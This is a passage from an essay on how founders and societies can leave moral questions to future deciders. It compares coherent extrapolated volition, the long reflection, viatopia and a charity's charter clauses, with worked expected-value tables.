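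The best-known proposal of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition*. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition*, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to take box B. A machine that gave him box A would obey his request but wouldn't help him get the diamond.

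Yudkowsky then extends the idea well beyond simple facts. The machine would predict what people would want if they:

1. *knew more*, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes;
2. *thought faster*, so that they noticed a better plan that would otherwise take them another week;
3. *were more the people they wished they were*. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include the murder;
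4. *had grown up farther together*, because people learn from one another and would not develop as they do if each sat alone in a padded cell.

The machine would also track how reliable each prediction was. Yudkowsky calls it *spread* when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, *muddle* when they contradict one another, and *distance* when the present person would struggle to understand them. Next it would look for wishes on which many people's volitions agreed, weighing strength and clarity as well as numbers. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons nobody can now follow, the machine shouldn't make everyone eat it, but it should perhaps stop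 people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Where the course of humanity depends on decisions people have yet to make, the machine should leave the options open.

Finally, people's extrapolated wishes could change the process itself. Yudkowsky regards it as an *initial dynamic*, a starting point that humanity might replace with a different machine, a constitution or nothing at all. While writing, he made his own rules about agreement optional, because a process that starts by requiring compromise may never be able to drop that requirement.

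This makes the proposal unusually open, but somebody still has to choose where it starts. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would count the human beings alive when the machine starts and let them decide whether to admit chimpanzees. Pigs would matter only if people's improved wishes made them matter. He thinks this is safer than letting each individual's volition govern a separate world, because a collective can later choose to divide, whereas separated individuals could not reunite. Still, humans would at first decide the founder's question about animals, and they are the only species that benefits from excluding them.

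The proposal also depends on how far people's improved wishes would agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument about free parameters suggests that those wishes might agree on little. Yudkowsky says that if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop and call a programmer, or shut down. That is sensible, but someone would still have to make the original choice. If the machine does reach an answer, nobody can easily check it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a *Last Judge*, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But the judge might veto moral progress because it shocked him. Yudkowsky notes that many Americans of 1800, shown the America of 2000, would have been horrified by interracial marriage.

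Bostrom also discusses telling the machine to do what is morally right. This avoids choosing whose wishes count, and a moral realist who distrusts human wishes should find it attractive. The instruction has no clear meaning if there are no moral truths, and if there are, following them might require sacrifices that people would refuse to make. So he considers a compromise in which the machine follows humanity's extrapolated wishes, but only within what is morally permissible.

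The founder could write a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's idea into her charter: "The trustees shall do what the founder would have wanted had she known what they know." This would settle very little, because trustees who favoured animals and trustees who didn't would both say that a better-informed founder would have agreed with them, and she would no longer be there to correct either group.

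### The long reflection

The long reflection that MacAskill and Toby Ord propose would leave the reasoning to living people. Robin Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) quotes the plan from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low and stable level, then reflect on what it truly wants, and only afterwards take bold steps that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology. Before each such step, people would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims, but they would not have to finish moral philosophy. Supporters guess that the reflection would take anywhere from centuries to a million years.

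Hanson, an economist, objects that ordinary life produces irreversible change. People make many small choices about work, family and technology, and these tend to go in the same direction. Even if nobody plans it, within a few decades they add up to changes that society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

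Felix Stocker raises a related difficulty in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. To make the world safe enough for a long reflection, people might first have to create radically different political institutions, which is the kind of momentous choice they were supposed to postpone. He also asks why people who could cooperate on philosophy for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the objection, one participant suggests forbidding only irreversible changes and permitting those that are extremely hard to reverse. Another replies that if cost is no limit, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. A third doubts that people would accept the restrictions, since no government could fund research into Alzheimer's disease and also forbid every treatment that extended life beyond 120 years. Some defenders accept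 that a long reflection would be unpleasant but think the likely alternatives are worse. They also point out that for most of history people lived in societies that barely changed.

Ord replied in the comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). He says that he and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people had shown that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. He says they never proposed banning all new technology. He would also be cautious about giving the process a formal structure because, he says, people improved their moral views over three thousand years through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, without anyone in charge. He wants that messy process to continue.

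This answers the charge that a long reflection would freeze society, but that is only part of the objection. If any one country or company could take a forbidden step, every country would have to accept inspection and enforcement, perhaps for thousands of years. The looser version needs less control, but it also protects less against drift, because if ordinary life goes on changing, people's values will change with it through the small, correlated choices that Hanson describes.

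Dai doubts that more time to think would be enough. He argues that people lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, care a great deal about status, and fall easily for flattery and plausible arguments. They would have to correct these flaws before they could safely use extremely powerful technology, and the attempt might fail. His main reason for hope is that people have somehow made progress on them before. Ord agrees with most of this but would still secure humanity against disasters first. Dai thinks humanity is secure only once the correction is largely complete, because flawed people may take a wrong turn they can't undo, or end the process early out of overconfidence.

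Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that, as a safeguard, people could commit now to rejecting any future values that almost everyone in 2026 would hate, but points out that earlier civilisations would have used such a rule to make wives obey their husbands for ever.

MacAskill's viatopia is a more general aim than the long reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares a society seeking it to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can see that they should climb to higher ground. The essay rejects designing a perfect society, because past generations confidently designed ones that horrify their descendants. It also rejects just solving the most urgent problem each time, because the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and people will need a way to choose among them.

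MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, things such as health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever else they want. A society might have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill would add conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win. On this view, the long reflection is one possible viatopia.

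MacAskill's list, which he calls provisional, includes keeping options open, but also enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. That stability is a form of entrenchment, and it would raise Kant's and Jefferson's objections again if the arrangements turned out to be bad.

### What no arrangement leaves open

Anyone who leaves a decision to later people has to say who will decide and how, and those rules shape the answer. For example, a board that only donors may join will probably treat animals differently from one that reserves seats for vets.

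| Arrangement | Who decides later | Fixed now | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | The members at the time | Membership and voting rules | A faction or a fashion wins one vote |
| Supermajority | A large share of the members | The same, and the threshold | A minority blocks a correction |
| Unamendable clause | Nobody, unless people replace the whole document | The verdict | A mistake lasts |
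| *Cy-près* | A court or regulator | The donor's purpose, as nearly as possible | The court updates the means and leaves a moral error alone |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A machine's model of people's improved wishes | Whose wishes count, and what improves them | The wishes don't agree, or nobody can check the model |
| Long reflection | Humanity, after long debate | Which steps must wait, and who enforces the delay | Control becomes oppressive, or values drift |
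| Viatopia | A society in good conditions | What counts as good conditions | People disagree about the conditions or can't maintain them |

The deciding body could change some of these rules later, but only by using the rules it started with, so the founder can leave more or fewer questions open but not all of them. The founder can choose starting rules that are less likely to be wrong than a permanent verdict about animals, or whose errors would be easier to notice and correct.

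### Three clauses for the founder

She drafts three versions for her board of nine trustees.

- **Permanent.** "The foundation shall benefit human beings only. The trustees have no power to change this clause."
- **Supermajority.** "The foundation shall benefit human beings only, unless at least six trustees vote to remove this restriction."
- **Periodic review.** "The foundation shall benefit human beings only. Every 25 years the trustees shall publish the best arguments for and against this restriction, invite objections, and vote. Six votes shall remove it, and six votes at a later review shall restore it."

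To compare them, she reuses her earlier figures: a 0.56 chance that useful reasoning continues, and an open board that would then drop a wrong restriction 90% of the time and a right one 40% of the time. A simple majority of nine behaves almost exactly like this if each trustee, voting independently, has a 70% chance of voting to drop a wrong restriction and a 46% chance of voting to drop a right one. She can then work out what happens when dropping it takes six votes instead of five. With 40 years of work at stake and 60% confidence in the restriction, each clause is worth:

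0.56 × 40 × (0.4 × chance of dropping a wrong restriction − 0.6 × chance of dropping a right one)

| Clause | Drops a wrong restriction | Drops a right restriction | Value | Cost of waiting | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple majority | 90% | 40% | 2.7 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Six votes of nine | 73% | 18% | 4.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Four reviews in a century | 96% | 33% | 4.2 | 3 | 1.2 |

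The extra vote prevents more than half of the mistaken changes and fewer than a fifth of the good ones. In her decision rule, it lowers the chance of a changed verdict from 0.34 to 0.22 but raises the chance that a changed verdict is right from 0.60 to 0.73. Requiring too many votes would reduce the clause's value. It would be worth 3.4 with seven votes, 1.6 with eight, and only about 0.35 with all nine, because a single stubborn trustee could then block any correction.

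This assumes that the trustees judge independently. If they read the same books, or one faction chooses all of them, they will vote together, and a proposal that gets five votes will usually get nine. Requiring a supermajority would then give little more protection than requiring a simple majority. The founder could guard against this by having different bodies appoint different trustees, or by requiring a second vote ten years after the first, when some of the trustees will have been replaced.

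The permanent clause avoids the drawbacks of waiting, and drift can't formally change it. But the trustees' interpretation of it could still drift. They might decide that a sanctuary for old horses benefits human beings because people enjoy visiting it, and a later board might decide that it doesn't.

The review clause is the most likely to correct a mistake, and would probably do so sooner. It costs more, because every 25 years the trustees must commission research, hear campaigners and argue, and she allows an extra year's worth of work for that. Each review could also introduce a mistake. If the restriction is right, a board has an 18% chance of dropping it at any one review, and over four reviews the chance that some board drops it is 55%. If later boards couldn't restore it, the clause would be worth only 1.5. Since they can, its value stays at 4.2, assuming each board judges afresh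 rather than defending its predecessors' decisions.

The default when the trustees fail to agree also matters a lot. Suppose she followed Jefferson and let the restriction lapse at the first review unless six trustees voted to keep it. The same trustees, with the same opinions, would then drop a correct restriction 66% of the time, and the clause would have a slightly negative value. Madison worried that good laws would lapse because nobody managed to renew them, and the same can happen to a charity's restrictions.

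These figures favor the supermajority clause over the other two, but only on the assumption that someone will put the question to a vote. Jefferson doubted that people reliably use a power of repeal, and trustees with a comfortable routine may never raise a subject that divides them. If she thinks the chance that they will raise it is below about 78%, the review clause is worth more to her despite its higher cost.
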